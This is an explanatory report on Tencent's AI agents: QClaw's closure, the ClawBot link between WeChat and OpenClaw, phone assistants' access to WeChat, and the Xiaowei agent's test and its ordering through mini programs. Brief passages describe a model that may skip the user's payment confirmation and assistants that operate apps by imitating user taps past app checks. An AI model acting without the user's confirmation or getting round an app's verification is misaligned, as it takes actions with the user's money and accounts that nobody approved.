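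QClaw was convenient, but its users relied on Tencent's service even though OpenClaw itself ran on their own computers. People who installed OpenClaw themselves can keep running it after the closure, whatever Tencent decides, because it is open source. WorkBuddy contains none of OpenClaw's code, so QClaw users who move there take their data to a different agent. Those who want to stay with OpenClaw can install it themselves and reach it from WeChat through ClawBot.

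TMTPost's *QClaw停运、用户被迁往WorkBuddy*, an opinion piece, doubts whether QClaw's simple way of controlling a home computer from WeChat will survive in WorkBuddy. WorkBuddy already offers basic control through a local mode in its mini program, which sends instructions and files to a computer that is switched on. It is unclear whether beginners will find WorkBuddy, a larger office product, as easy to use.

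Tencent gave only a general reason for the decision. A representative told 郑 (2026, *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营*) that the company wanted to pool its resources and offer a better agent service. The opinion piece in TMTPost suggests two more specific motives: running several similar agents duplicates costs, and an agent meant to learn about its user learns less if the user's history is scattered across several products. Both make sense, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu were also merging their agents in the summer of 2026.

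奇点湃 argues that the deciding factor was money. It says QClaw was the Tencent agent furthest from earning revenue and proved that free consumer agents don't make money. The token figures from March support the concern about costs. But by September QClaw was selling subscriptions and credits, so it was no longer purely free, and without its revenue figures it is hard to tell how far it was from covering its costs.

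### Did Tencent's teams compete?

Tencent is known for letting several teams build similar products and backing the one that does best. Chinese commentators call this "horse racing". The most famous winner is WeChat, which beat two other teams inside the company, according to 奇点湃.

An unnamed Tencent insider told Lu in March that QClaw was a product of this approach, with several teams developing competing products in parallel. Zhang denied this when she left, writing in a post quoted in Yicai's *腾讯QClaw产品经理张舒昱离职 称内部并无“赛马”* (2026) that there had never been any horse racing inside the company. She said that QClaw and WorkBuddy had the same boss, that the same people had at times worked on attracting users to both, and that each product had its own mission. Jiemian News asked Tencent about this but had received no answer when 杨's *消息称腾讯龙虾QClaw产品经理张舒昱已离职* (2026) covered her departure.

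The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zhang gives good evidence against a feud between separate parts of the company, but one boss can still have two teams try different approaches and then choose between them, which is close to what the insider described.

The products give some support to the insider. In March, WorkBuddy was for office tasks and could run several agents at once, while QClaw's main feature was control from WeChat. This difference shrank quickly. WorkBuddy had its own WeChat mini program before the end of March. In April, a major new version of QClaw added multiple agents and connections to other applications. On 11 May, QClaw gained a shared workspace for local files and Tencent's online documents, less than two weeks after WorkBuddy had connected to the same document service.

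Neither source is neutral. Lu does not say how close the anonymous insider was to either team. Zhang gave her name and knew QClaw better than almost anyone, but she had an obvious reason to dislike the idea that her product was losing a race. It seems very likely that Tencent knowingly let two overlapping agents develop side by side, but there is much less evidence that its managers set up a contest that only one would survive.

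In March, Sun suggested another purpose for QClaw: Tencent would offer it free to get the public used to agents, then earn its money from WorkBuddy and from renting out cloud servers. Moving QClaw's users to WorkBuddy fits this prediction well, but it doesn't show that Tencent had planned the move from the start. QClaw also sold subscriptions, which suggests that Tencent hoped for a time to earn money from QClaw directly.

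## How WeChat opened to outside agents

QClaw could use WeChat because Tencent made both. Until March 2026, people who had installed OpenClaw themselves had no official way to reach it from WeChat, and Tencent had repeatedly stopped phone makers' assistants from operating the app. Tencent then opened access through ClawBot in March, for people with their own OpenClaw agent, and through an arrangement with five Chinese phone makers in June.

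### Why Tencent kept outside software out

Tencent's *Standards of Weixin Account Usage* (2024) forbid using WeChat through software that Tencent has not authorised. The banned tools include programs that grab "red packets", which are gifts of money sent in chats, and programs that forward messages with one tap. Tencent can respond with anything from a warning to blocking the account. It can also authorise an outside program at any time without changing the rule.

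Tencent had been defending WeChat in this way for years. In 2017 Huawei's Honor Magic phone suggested restaurants based on its owner's WeChat conversations, and Tencent reported Huawei to regulators over privacy, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). In 2020 Tencent blocked links from Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, again citing privacy. Both apps compete with Tencent's WeCom, so it may also have had a commercial motive.

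Phone makers tried again in 2023 and 2024 with assistants that operated apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. To send a red packet, such an assistant would open WeChat, search for the friend, tap the plus sign, enter the amount and start the payment. Tencent soon blocked this, according to Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms*. The method was also fragile, because a change to WeChat's layout could make the assistant tap the wrong button or person.

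The best-documented dispute involved ByteDance, which launched the Nubia M153 with the phone maker ZTE on 1 December 2025. The 3,499-yuan prototype phone had an assistant based on ByteDance's Doubao model. A permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system software, let the assistant simulate touches in any app. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that within days of the launch, owners who used the assistant to run WeChat saw a message about an abnormal "login environment", and WeChat logged them out.

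ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, made no payments and did not store screen contents in the cloud. ByteDance still disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

Tencent denied acting deliberately and suggested that the assistant had triggered WeChat's security controls. That is plausible, since a program that taps the screen by itself behaves much like the software these controls are meant to catch. The apps of two large Chinese banks, which have no chatbot competing with Doubao, also told users to turn the assistant off. But Tencent clearly approved of the result. In January, Pony Ma told employees that recording users' screens and uploading the recordings to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" (Zheng, 2026, *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration*). ByteDance's assurance about storage doesn't fully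 address this concern, because a company can process screen contents in the cloud without storing them. The screen also shows messages from the user's friends, who have not agreed to share them.

Tencent had money at stake too. Apps make money from the time people spend in them, and users who give every order to a phone's assistant have less reason to open the app. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security company Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that the underlying fight was over who controls the gateway to users' data.

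A Chinese standards committee on cloud computing supported part of Tencent's position. In guidelines issued on the day the Nubia phone launched, it said agents must not get around an app's verification by imitating the user. It favoured "dual authorisation", in which the user and the app both approve an agent's actions, but expected that building a robust system would take time.

### ClawBot and the path of a message

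On 22 March, Tencent launched ClawBot, a WeChat contact that passes messages between users and their own OpenClaw agents, The Standard reported. ClawBot contains no model of its own.

Tencent released the ClawBot plugin gradually and only to individual users, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s WeChat launches ClawBot plugin supporting OpenClaw AI framework and multi-modal interactions* (2026). At first, the plugin required the latest iPhone version of WeChat, and few Android users had access.

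Tencent's guide *WeChat*, published with the plugin, explains how to link an account. The user runs a command on the machine where OpenClaw is installed, scans the resulting QR code with WeChat, and confirms. The plugin then saves a token, a kind of password for the connection, on that machine.

Suppose someone on a train asks ClawBot for the agenda of tomorrow's meeting:

1. WeChat sends the message to Tencent's servers.
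2. The plugin on the home computer regularly asks those servers for new messages. Each request can stay open for about 35 seconds, so a new message normally arrives almost at once.
3. The plugin passes the message to OpenClaw, which finds the agenda using its model and tools.
4. The plugin sends the file back through Tencent's servers, with a second token that ties the reply to the conversation.

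Users and agents can exchange text, images, voice messages, files and video. All of it passes through Tencent, even when the phone and the computer are in the same room. The plugin encrypts images and files before uploading them, but it includes the key in the message it sends through Tencent's servers. The encryption can therefore protect a file from outsiders who obtain the stored copy, but not from Tencent.

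Tencent's terms for ClawBot describe the company as a carrier of messages. According to Shouyi's summary in *WeChat Integration OpenClaw* (2026), Tencent does not store the conversations and takes no responsibility for the agent's output. It does record IP addresses, device information and a log of operations, and it checks messages and may block them. Tencent can inspect a message without keeping it, but the claim that it does not store conversations can't be strictly true, because each message has to wait on a server until the plugin collects it.

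The user's own computer may keep more. Tencent's *openclaw-weixin* describes a later version of the plugin that saves recent messages there so the agent can understand a reply that quotes one of them. By default, it keeps up to 10,000 text records per account for 30 days, and images and other media for 7 days.

### What the agent cannot reach

The plugin gives OpenClaw access to one conversation, the user's chat with ClawBot. It provides no way to read the user's other chats, search the contact list or write to a friend in the user's name. OpenClaw's own page about the plugin, *WeChat*, confirms that it declares support for direct chats only, so the agent can't join a group. A user who wants a group discussion summarised has to copy or forward the text to ClawBot. In March the agent also couldn't start a conversation, according to Shouyi.

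*Tencent Did Not Open WeChat* (2026), an analysis of the plugin's code, points out that the plugin lets WeChat control OpenClaw but does not let OpenClaw manage WeChat. Many people had expected agents to run group chats or answer friends for them.

These limits apply only to the plugin. An OpenClaw agent with permission to control the screen could in principle click through the desktop version of WeChat, as the Doubao assistant did on a phone, though Tencent's account rules would still forbid it.

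Several people can link their WeChat accounts to the same OpenClaw installation. In the early version, they shared one conversation history by default, so if a couple shared an agent, one partner's questions could affect the answers the other received. Tencent's guide includes a command to separate the conversations.

The user can disconnect ClawBot by disabling the plugin on the computer. OpenClaw warns that version 2.4.8 of the plugin ignores OpenClaw's usual system for approving who can message the agent. The plugin normally accepts messages from the person who scanned the QR code, but if it has no saved user ID, it accepts any message that reaches it. OpenClaw advises people who need its approval system to disable the plugin until Tencent fixes this.

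Tencent can also restrict or end the service at any time under its ClawBot terms. It reserves the right to restrict features without notice in its general licence agreement for WeChat.

Accounts differ on whether Tencent opened the channel to other agents. Kuo, in *OpenClaw lands in WeChat*, calls ClawBot a platform "open to all agents". *Tencent Did Not Open WeChat* found on 21 March that Tencent offered outside developers no registration, console or formal terms, and concluded that Tencent had released a product, not a platform.

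Later evidence falls somewhere in between. Alibaba Cloud is Tencent's biggest cloud rival, and its *Integrate OpenClaw with WeChat* explains how customers can link an agent it hosts to WeChat, though that agent is still OpenClaw. Obsidian's *Wechatian* page describes a plugin for the note-taking program. The plugin also links to WeChat with a QR code and appears as a bot contact, so it very likely uses the same channel. Tencent's guide describes the message formats in enough detail for a programmer to attempt such a connection, but developers have little protection if Tencent later decides to disconnect them.

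### Calls and messages through a phone's assistant

On 4 June 2026 a Tencent customer service representative confirmed that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo on what Tencent calls "agent-to-agent" access. The representative told Li that this access mainly let a phone's assistant call specified friends by voice or video and send them messages (*Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages*, 2026). Tencent planned to improve the functions gradually, depending on each partner's progress.

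Honor was the first to let phone owners ask its assistant, YOYO, to call or message someone on WeChat. A source told Caixin that half of Honor's active devices already supported this (*Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants*, 2026). The other four companies were introducing it gradually.

The assistant can now send instructions to WeChat instead of operating the screen. If someone says "call Wang Min on WeChat", the assistant interprets the request and sends an instruction through an encrypted connection. WeChat then places the call and reports the result. Cheng calls this dual authorisation because both the user and WeChat must permit the action.

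That removes the two clearest dangers of the older method. The assistant doesn't need to see the conversations on the screen, and it can't tap the wrong button after a redesign. It can still mishear a name, in which case WeChat would call the wrong person.

The arrangement also leaves the final decision on access to Tencent. Martin Lau had told investors in May that an operating system offering an agent must get permission from apps, and that otherwise it was taking from them. A Tencent insider quoted by Cheng said that a phone agent that can't call WeChat is not a true system-level agent, and that Tencent would open the channel when it chose. Phone makers had little bargaining power, because their customers can change phones more easily than they can leave WeChat.

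### The two channels compared

Through ClawBot, a user can send orders from WeChat to an agent elsewhere. The phone arrangement lets an assistant outside WeChat send orders into it, and is the only one of the two that lets outside software contact the user's friends.

| | ClawBot | Phone assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action | The user, by messaging the ClawBot contact | The user, by asking the phone's assistant |
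| What the agent may do | Reply in that chat, and work on the computer within the permissions given to OpenClaw | Start a call with a named friend or send that friend a message |
| What it may read in WeChat | Whatever the user sends to ClawBot | No access to chats announced; WeChat returns the result of the request |
| Who can switch it off | The user or Tencent | The user or Tencent, by refusing authorisation |

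The entries for phone assistants are based on the accounts that Li and Cheng obtained from Tencent, which are less detailed than the published plugin. They don't show how much information WeChat returns with a result. It might return only "call failed", or it might reveal more, such as a list of five contacts named Wang.

### Whether Tencent's policy really changed

*WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) presents the June arrangement as a reversal of Tencent's earlier reluctance to open the app. *Tencent's AI gamble runs through WeChat* (ciw.news) argues that Tencent wants WeChat to become the connection every agent needs to reach real-world services. On this view, opening the app serves Tencent's aim, because agents can't come to depend on a service that shuts them all out.

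There is good evidence that WeChat became more open to outside agents. Xiaomi had advertised an assistant that placed WeChat calls, but Tencent's blocks ended such features. In 2026 Tencent was working with Xiaomi to provide almost the same function. ClawBot was also a considerable step for a company whose rules ban unauthorised tools, because the connected agent can run any model and Tencent has no control over what it does on the user's computer.

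Still, the change was smaller than the headlines suggest. Chang notes that Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, so even the phone feature had a precedent. The functions Tencent described in June did not include sending red packets, which Honor had once promoted. Tencent also did not relax its opposition to assistants that read the screen. Ma had repeated his criticism of them shortly before the phone arrangement became public.

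Tencent changed its policy on what outside agents may do in WeChat, but it still decides which agents get access. That control matters most to ByteDance and Alibaba. Phone makers buy access to ByteDance's Doubao models, and Oppo, Vivo and Honor have put Alibaba's Qwen agent on some phones, but the June arrangement was for the phones' built-in assistants. A ByteDance model might help such an assistant understand a request without giving ByteDance its own access to WeChat.

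Tencent also left taxi bookings and takeaway orders out of both channels. *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant* (Zheng, 2026) reported that the company began testing those tasks later in June with its own assistant, Xiaowei.

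## The WeChat agent, from the March report to the Xiaowei test

Xiaowei had been in development for at least a year when Tencent gave it to its first outside users on 20 June 2026. The people who described the project to The Information in March expected Tencent to release it to everyone by the end of September, but Tencent had not done so by early December.

### What Tencent had already said

According to a partial transcript from Longport, Martin Lau told investors in November 2025 that WeChat would ideally launch an agent eventually, so the project was less secret than The Information's "top-secret" headline suggests. He argued that the app can both learn what people want and carry it out. For example, if a friend suggests hotpot on Friday in a WeChat chat, the user can book a table through a mini program and pay the deposit with WeChat Pay.

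Pony Ma was less tentative, speaking of "our effort in developing agentic AI capabilities within Weixin", according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. So four months before the leak, Tencent had told investors that work was under way. Managers gave modest examples, such as helping people choose products and deal with sellers after a purchase, and described this as a long-term aim.

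### The reports of March 2026

The Information reported on 10 March, citing four sources, that Tencent hoped to overtake Alibaba and ByteDance with an agent that could work across millions of mini programs. According to CnTechPost's account of the report, the sources said the project had begun no later than the first half of 2025.

The WeChat team was also testing models from other Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as Drecksler (2026) noted on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks. The product was meant to overtake Alibaba, but Tencent's own models were behind. Tencent had hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead their development only the previous September.

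Two days later the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that the WeChat team was building its own language model. According to CnTechPost's *Tencent plans to launch AI model and agent for WeChat in 2026*, the model already had its basic capabilities and an internal code name, and the team expected to release it in 2026. Developers would first use it to build agents for mini programs. WeChat hoped to later draw on people's long-term behaviour in the app.

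36Kr also described a December 2025 meeting where WeChat's executives reviewed their approach to AI. They concluded that WeChat needed built-in AI tools that didn't rely on other companies' systems. They also thought that AI could help people find information and get things done, but could not replace their relationships with each other. One source told 36Kr that the team was anxious not to make users feel watched. Xiao Sijia, who wrote the story, explains in the English version on the news site KrASIA that people discuss private matters on WeChat because they assume their data is secure there.

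The two reports fit together, since a team can test other companies' models while it builds its own. Both still depended on unnamed sources.

Lau confirmed the project on Tencent's results call of 18 March. He said the excitement around OpenClaw had shown the risks of letting AI act without supervision, and that Tencent wanted its agents to be useful to the general public as well as to early adopters.

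Lau gave no date for the agent. Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026) reports that Tencent named a month for its next language model, so the company probably left out the agent's date deliberately.

### From prototype to test

By the beginning of June, Tencent had a working prototype. Two people with knowledge of the plan told the Financial Times that the company hoped to begin the compliance process for a public launch that month (*Tencent moves closer to launching AI agent for China's most-used app*). It would then test the agent with a small group of outside users and release it in phases. It had not set a public launch date because nobody knew how long compliance would take.

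One of these people called the release Tencent's highest strategic priority but gave reasons to expect delay. The prototype completed tasks smoothly, but Tencent was struggling to find enough computing power for a mass release. Its executives wanted to get every aspect right, which could mean long testing and many rounds of changes. Early internal estimates suggested a full release would be very expensive.

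The test with outside users began less than three weeks later. On 20 June some people found a new icon, a robot with green eyes, at the top left of WeChat's main screen. It opened an assistant labelled as a test version. Tencent's customer service told a reporter that this was a small-scale test and the company had not decided on a launch date, according to 财联社's *微信“小微”来了！数百万个小程序有了AI“总控台”* (2026). The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026) reported that Tencent publicly confirmed the test within days.

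Stanciuc (2026) was more definite about the launch, writing in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was aiming for the third quarter. That target most likely came from The Information's sources, because Tencent's staff were still declining to give a date.

Xiaowei runs mainly on WeLM, a model developed by the WeChat team, and uses DeepSeek for some requests. The first evidence was Xiaowei's description of itself, which is weak evidence because chatbots are often wrong about which model they run on. But customer service confirmed that Xiaowei combines Tencent's own models with open-source ones, and Stanciuc describes the same division of work.

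WeChat's AI team released an earlier model called WeLM in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The version in Xiaowei must be far more capable, and 黄 (2026), in *这次，微信赌上了一切*, reports that it can take in 128,000 tokens at once, roughly 90,000 to 100,000 Chinese characters. It may well be the model that 36Kr described in March, though nobody has confirmed this. It is more surprising that Hunyuan, Tencent's flagship model, isn't Xiaowei's main model, because Lau said in March that improvements to Hunyuan would allow Tencent to offer agent abilities unique to WeChat.

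### What Xiaowei does and what it leaves to the user

People can open Xiaowei by tapping the icon or swiping right on the main screen. They can also open it inside a chat, from the menu that appears when they press on a message, and from articles and videos. A self-published column, 新浪网's *微信AI助手小微灰度测试新增16个AI入口，你被选中了吗？* (2026), counted 16 such entry points by 19 August. Each one gives Xiaowei the material the user is looking at.

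Users previously had to forward messages to Yuanbao if they wanted it to summarise a group chat. Xiaowei can read the group chat the user opens it from and pick out the main points, unread messages and tasks. It can also answer questions about the user's payment, exercise and location records in WeChat. As of June, Tencent had not given it general access to all of a user's chats.

For tasks that affect other people or cost money, the user stays involved:

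| Request | What Xiaowei does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Message a friend | Drafts the message | Confirms before it goes out |
| Set a reminder | Creates it | Nothing more |
| Order a takeaway | Finds the shop and fills in the order | Confirms the payment |
| Book a cinema ticket | Works through the mini program | Opens the mini program and completes the last step |
| Make a small personal tool | Builds it from a description | Asks for changes to its style and layout |

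The first three rows come from 黄's account of the test version. The cinema ticket example comes from *微信6年来最大改版*, a review by the technology columnist 卫夕指北, who used Xiaowei for a day. Xiaowei can also change WeChat's settings, place calls, create images and open mini programs to book a hospital appointment or buy coffee.

The small tools impressed several testers. A user can describe an expense tracker or a notebook in ordinary language and have a working version within minutes, without registering it or setting up a server. Only the person who made the tool can use it, which makes it much less useful than a normal mini program but also prevents a badly made tool from causing trouble for anyone else.

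### What the reviewers found

黄 found testers sharply divided over the agent. Some saw it as a built-in chatbot that could read files, send messages and set reminders, and thought it added little. Those who had tried the mini programs and small tools were more likely to call it the most disruptive update in WeChat's history. Many office workers liked the summaries of long documents and group chats.

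卫夕指北 was impressed by how finished Xiaowei felt, and thought Tencent had designed it for people who don't normally use AI. By default it takes voice input and reads its answers aloud, which is convenient in the street but awkward in an open-plan office. Users can turn off the spoken answers, but Xiaowei returns to voice input each time they open it, even if they had switched to the keyboard.

Xiaowei also keeps everything in one conversation, while ChatGPT and Doubao let people start a new one for each subject. The single conversation makes Xiaowei as familiar as a chat with a friend, but 卫夕指北 points out that it would become a problem if Xiaowei took on longer jobs. Someone who asked it to follow five things at once would have to look for all five in the same stream of messages.

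Xiaowei was weakest at acting through mini programs, the ability that the March report had emphasised. Tencent's developer documents describe a way for a mini program to show its functions directly in Xiaowei's window. But 卫夕指北 found that Xiaowei often still worked by reading the screen, and left the last step to the user. Tencent had opposed screen reading when ByteDance's phone assistant used it on WeChat. A company reading screens in its own app is different from an outsider doing so, but the method is just as likely to fail when a layout changes.

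虎嗅网's *微信6年来最大改版* (2026), a summary of the same review, suggests that Xiaowei leaves orders unfinished for a commercial reason. If Xiaowei did everything itself, people would stop visiting the mini programs and the businesses behind them would become suppliers that users never see, so Tencent has a reason to keep sending users to the mini programs. 卫夕指北 doubts that a taxi company or a phone-credit seller cares much about such visits, and warns that people may move to Alipay or Doubao if Xiaowei makes them do too much of the work.

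This explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that few mini programs were ready. Tencent had opened the necessary connection to developers only 12 days before the test began. The reviews are early impressions that show Xiaowei could get most of the way through an order in June, but they don't measure how often it succeeded or whether it was faster than ordering by hand.

### Two assistants arranging a dinner

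In September Tencent began testing a feature called Xiaowei AI Social, which lets one person's assistant contact a friend's assistant. Possible uses include arranging a meal, coordinating schedules and checking whether someone might be interested in a plan, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026).

Suppose Mei wants to have dinner with Jun next week. She asks her Xiaowei assistant to arrange it, and her assistant contacts Jun's. The two assistants compare free evenings and propose a time, such as Thursday at seven. Mei and Jun step in only to authorise something or make an important decision, such as whether to accept.

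This could save a dozen messages. But Mei would learn something about Jun's week from a reply such as "Jun is busy on Tuesday and Wednesday", and it is unclear how much an assistant may reveal before its user approves. Checking interest is even more delicate, because people often ask a vague question first so that a friend can decline gracefully, and an assistant might answer more bluntly than its user would have.

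The feature also comes close to the limit that WeChat's executives reportedly set in December 2025, when they concluded that AI could not replace social relationships, though scheduling is arguably just a chore. The columnist 卫夕指北 was already somewhat uneasy in June about Xiaowei drafting replies, and imagined a couple who both let it write their flirtatious messages. The columnist decided the worry was probably exaggerated, because people had long used search engines to help with love letters, but hoped Tencent would never let Xiaowei "like" friends' posts. A like shows a friend that someone has seen their post, so it would mean nothing if software gave it.

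Tencent was testing AI Social internally and had not announced who would get it or when. It was still rolling out Xiaowei on iPhones through staged testing at the time, according to Gizchina's *WeChat iOS newest Official Version Released With New Features* (2026).

### Thirty million daily users and a small model

Tencent gave its first user figure for Xiaowei on 18 November. Lau told investors that Xiaowei had reached 30 million daily users and that the company was still adding testers (东方财富网, *腾讯刘炽平：微信“小微”日活达3000万*, 2026).

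Xiaowei's 30 million daily users are three times the number Tencent gave for WorkBuddy on the same occasion, but only about 2% of the number of people who use WeChat each month. Tencent has not published how many people have access to Xiaowei, so we can't tell how popular it is among them. If 60 million people had access, half of them used it daily, compared with one in twenty if 600 million did.

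The figure also depends on what counts as use. Lau attributed some of the growth in activity to new entry points in articles and videos. Someone who taps a button to summarise an article may count as a daily user just like someone who orders lunch, though ordering lunch is much closer to what The Information described in March.

卫夕指北 predicted in June that Xiaowei could reach 500 to 800 million people within a year if Tencent released it to everyone, which would make it the world's second most used AI assistant after ChatGPT. The prediction cannot be tested yet because Tencent has not released Xiaowei to everyone.

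Lau also explained how Tencent intends to afford a full release. Many agents are available only to the few people who pay for them, but Xiaowei is meant for every WeChat user. Tencent therefore chose a small model, he said in remarks reported by 钛媒体's *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”*. A small model needs fewer calculations for each word it reads or writes, so each request costs less. However, small models usually make more mistakes on tasks with many steps, such as ordering through a mini program.

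He expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter after its full release than Yuanbao had early in the year. Tencent has not published Yuanbao's costs separately, but 虎嗅网 reports that Hunyuan, Yuanbao and Tencent's other new AI products together reduced operating profit by about 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which gives a rough ceiling. If Xiaowei cost that much, it would come to about 6 yuan per WeChat user per quarter. Xiaowei's actual cost should be well below this, since Yuanbao accounted for only part of the 8.8 billion.

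This is a big change from the "very costly" release that people inside Tencent expected in June. The small model probably explains much of it. But the comparison with Yuanbao makes Xiaowei's expected cost look low, because Tencent was spending heavily to promote Yuanbao around the Lunar New Year. Lau's forecast also assumes a certain amount of use per person. If Xiaowei became good enough for people to give it long tasks every day, it would cost more.

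Tencent has good reason to watch these costs. Its new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). That was well above the first-quarter loss.

### How the March forecasts turned out

| Forecast in March | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A limited test around the middle of 2026 | The test began on 20 June |
| Release to all users in the third quarter | Still a limited test on 18 November |
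| An agent that acts across millions of mini programs | In June, Xiaowei could use some mini programs but often left the last step to the user |
| Models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek under consideration | Mainly WeLM, with DeepSeek for some requests |
| A model from the WeChat team, public in 2026 (36Kr) | WeLM is in use in the test, but may not be the same model |

The Information's report was mostly accurate. Its sources were right about the agent's purpose and the start of the test, more than three months in advance. They were wrong about the full release, but had said it depended on the agent being ready. TechNode included that condition even in its very short summary.

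There is no sign of a full release since Lau's remarks in November. WeChat published a list of ten November feature updates on 7 December, and DoNews' *微信11月推出十大功能更新，覆盖小程序、公众号、视频号及企微* (2026) mentions no release of Xiaowei in its summary. The list is mostly for developers, businesses and people who publish on WeChat, so it might leave out a consumer feature, but the release of Tencent's most important new product to 1.4 billion people would hardly have gone unnoticed.

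Limited computing power is the best supported of several possible causes of the delay, because a source had named it as an obstacle before the test began. In August Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the company had shifted resources to WorkBuddy once it took off and lowered the priority of some other new AI products. Mitchell didn't name them, and the columnist 卫夕指北 took Yuanbao to be the main one, but WorkBuddy needs the same scarce chips as Xiaowei. The columnist also wrote in August that Tencent was still holding back Xiaowei's abilities.

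New American limits on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad took effect only in mid-November, so they can't explain why Tencent missed the third quarter. Lau said the limits would slow the training of the next Hunyuan model but, for now, didn't affect the computing that Tencent uses to run its existing models.

On the August call, Lau said the prototype had made Tencent surer of its plan for WeChat, in which a user gives an instruction and the system carries it out. He attached two conditions, that Tencent control the cost and satisfy users' need for privacy, according to 信報's *700丨劉熾平:AI可讓微信變得更智能 有望轉化為巨大價值*. By November he was saying that each new version was far more capable than the last, but that Xiaowei needed more connections to the services in WeChat, which would take time.

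## How the WeChat agent orders and pays through mini programs

For errands such as ordering coffee or booking a taxi, Xiaowei depends on businesses whose mini programs it can use. On 8 June 2026, 12 days before Xiaowei's first outside test, WeChat published guidance on connecting mini programs to its AI. A business can let WeChat analyse its mini program automatically or build a connection itself. Either way, Xiaowei prepares the order and the user pays.

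### One coffee, from request to pickup

A user might ask Xiaowei for a coffee under 30 yuan, not too sweet, to pick up nearby. The worked example in WeChat's developer guide is a simpler order, for a latte with less sugar from a named shop. The same steps apply to the user's request if the café has built its own connection.

The phone sends the request to WeChat's AI servers, where a language model interprets it. The 30-yuan limit is clear, though the model could fail to count a packaging fee. "Not too sweet" is vaguer, because the menu might offer half sugar, a little sugar and none. "Nearby" depends on the phone's location. WeChat's *API 支持列表*, a list of the operations open to connected mini programs, includes both precise and approximate location. With only an approximate location, the agent could choose a café on the wrong side of a railway line.

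The model then has to find a café, a step that is not in WeChat's example because the user names the shop. It can choose only among connected mini programs, so Xiaowei will not suggest the best café on the street if that café has not connected.

Once the model has chosen a café, WeChat's servers load the café's skill, which lists the functions the model can call and explains when to use them. One function might search the menu and another create an order. The model picks a function and fills in the details. The function runs on the phone, identifies the customer through their WeChat login and contacts the café's server, which creates an unpaid order.

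If the AI makes up a product number, the wrong drink might end up in the order. Tencent Cloud's developer guide, which includes a ready-made template for ordering coffee, addresses this problem in its worked example, a to-do list. In that example, an item's number must come from an earlier lookup, and the AI must ask the user for missing details instead of guessing. The guide also warns developers not to trust the values the AI fills in, so the café's server should check them again.

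WeChat then shows the order on a card in the conversation. The card is the user's best chance to notice that the order is for another branch or that the price is 32 yuan, but the café must have included those details and the user must read them.

The user taps "confirm payment", and WeChat Pay's checkout opens. In the version WeChat published in June, the tap sent a message back to the model, which called a payment function that opened the checkout. Tencent stopped this on 3 July, according to WeChat's change log, and now only a card or a mini program page handed over to the user can start a payment. The same restriction applies to choosing a delivery address, making a phone call and sharing a message.

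The change was sensible, because a model that can open the checkout might do so at the wrong moment. For example, according to TMTPost's October article *小微灰度的第130天*, the model may skip the user's confirmation if a function returns only an instruction such as "show the card" without stating what has happened so far. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so its details need some caution, but this one is consistent with Tencent's change.

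After the payment, the café's server confirms that the money has arrived, and Xiaowei shows the result. The café then makes the coffee and the customer collects it, as with an order placed by hand.

Changing the order later may be harder. In the launch version of WeChat's system, the session ended after 30 minutes in the background, and the next one started afresh. *Integrate WeChat Pay Skill*, a guide from CloudBase, Tencent's service for app developers, offers a template that lets customers check an order or get a refund by asking in the chat. A café without something similar would have to handle changes in its ordinary mini program or at the counter.

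According to 虎嗅网, a reporter from the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily asked Xiaowei for an iced drink without sugar and picked one of its suggestions. Meituan's takeaway mini program then opened with the shop, temperature and sugar level already filled in, and stopped at the payment page.

We can't judge from one drink order how often Xiaowei gets orders right. TMTPost reports that in media tests it did fairly well on short tasks, such as ordering coffee or checking an order, and clearly worse on tasks with more than three steps, but the article gives no success rates.

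### Two ways to connect a mini program

The owner of a mini program turns on the connection in its administration pages, and can use both modes at once, according to Coinlive.

Automatic mode requires almost no work from developers, who already submit each new version of a mini program to WeChat for review. With the owner's permission, WeChat reads the source code during that review and analyses the pages so that its AI can operate them. The owner gives up control over how the AI interprets the mini program. If the analysis mislabels a café's gift card button as the button for ordering a drink, the café has no instructions of its own to correct the error.

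Development mode gives the merchant that control but takes much more work. The merchant splits its service into separate functions, defines each one's inputs and outputs, and designs the cards that customers see. It also has to write down things that its customers or staff know without being told, such as that you have to pick a branch before looking at the menu.

The connection must then pass WeChat's evaluation. TMTPost reports that the connection needs at least 80 points each for delivering the service, ease of interaction and technical performance, and at least 60 for the range of situations it covers.

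Both modes differ from an agent that only reads the screen:

| | Screen reading | Automatic mode | Development mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent works from | An image of the current screen | The mini program's pages and WeChat's analysis of their code | Functions written for the agent |
| What the merchant does | Nothing, and it may not know | Gives permission | Builds and maintains the connection |
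| A likely failure | A pop-up covers the button | The analysis misjudges what a page is for | The model puts a wrong value into a function |

To select "less sugar", a screen-reading agent has to find those words in an image of the screen and tap the right spot. In automatic mode, WeChat analyses the page's code in advance, which should establish what the button does. In development mode, no button is needed because the model passes the café's code for "less sugar" directly to the ordering function.

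Automatic mode can still look like screen reading to a user because the AI works through pages made for people. This may be why 卫夕指北 thought in June that Xiaowei was often reading the screen, though Xiaowei may in fact have been.

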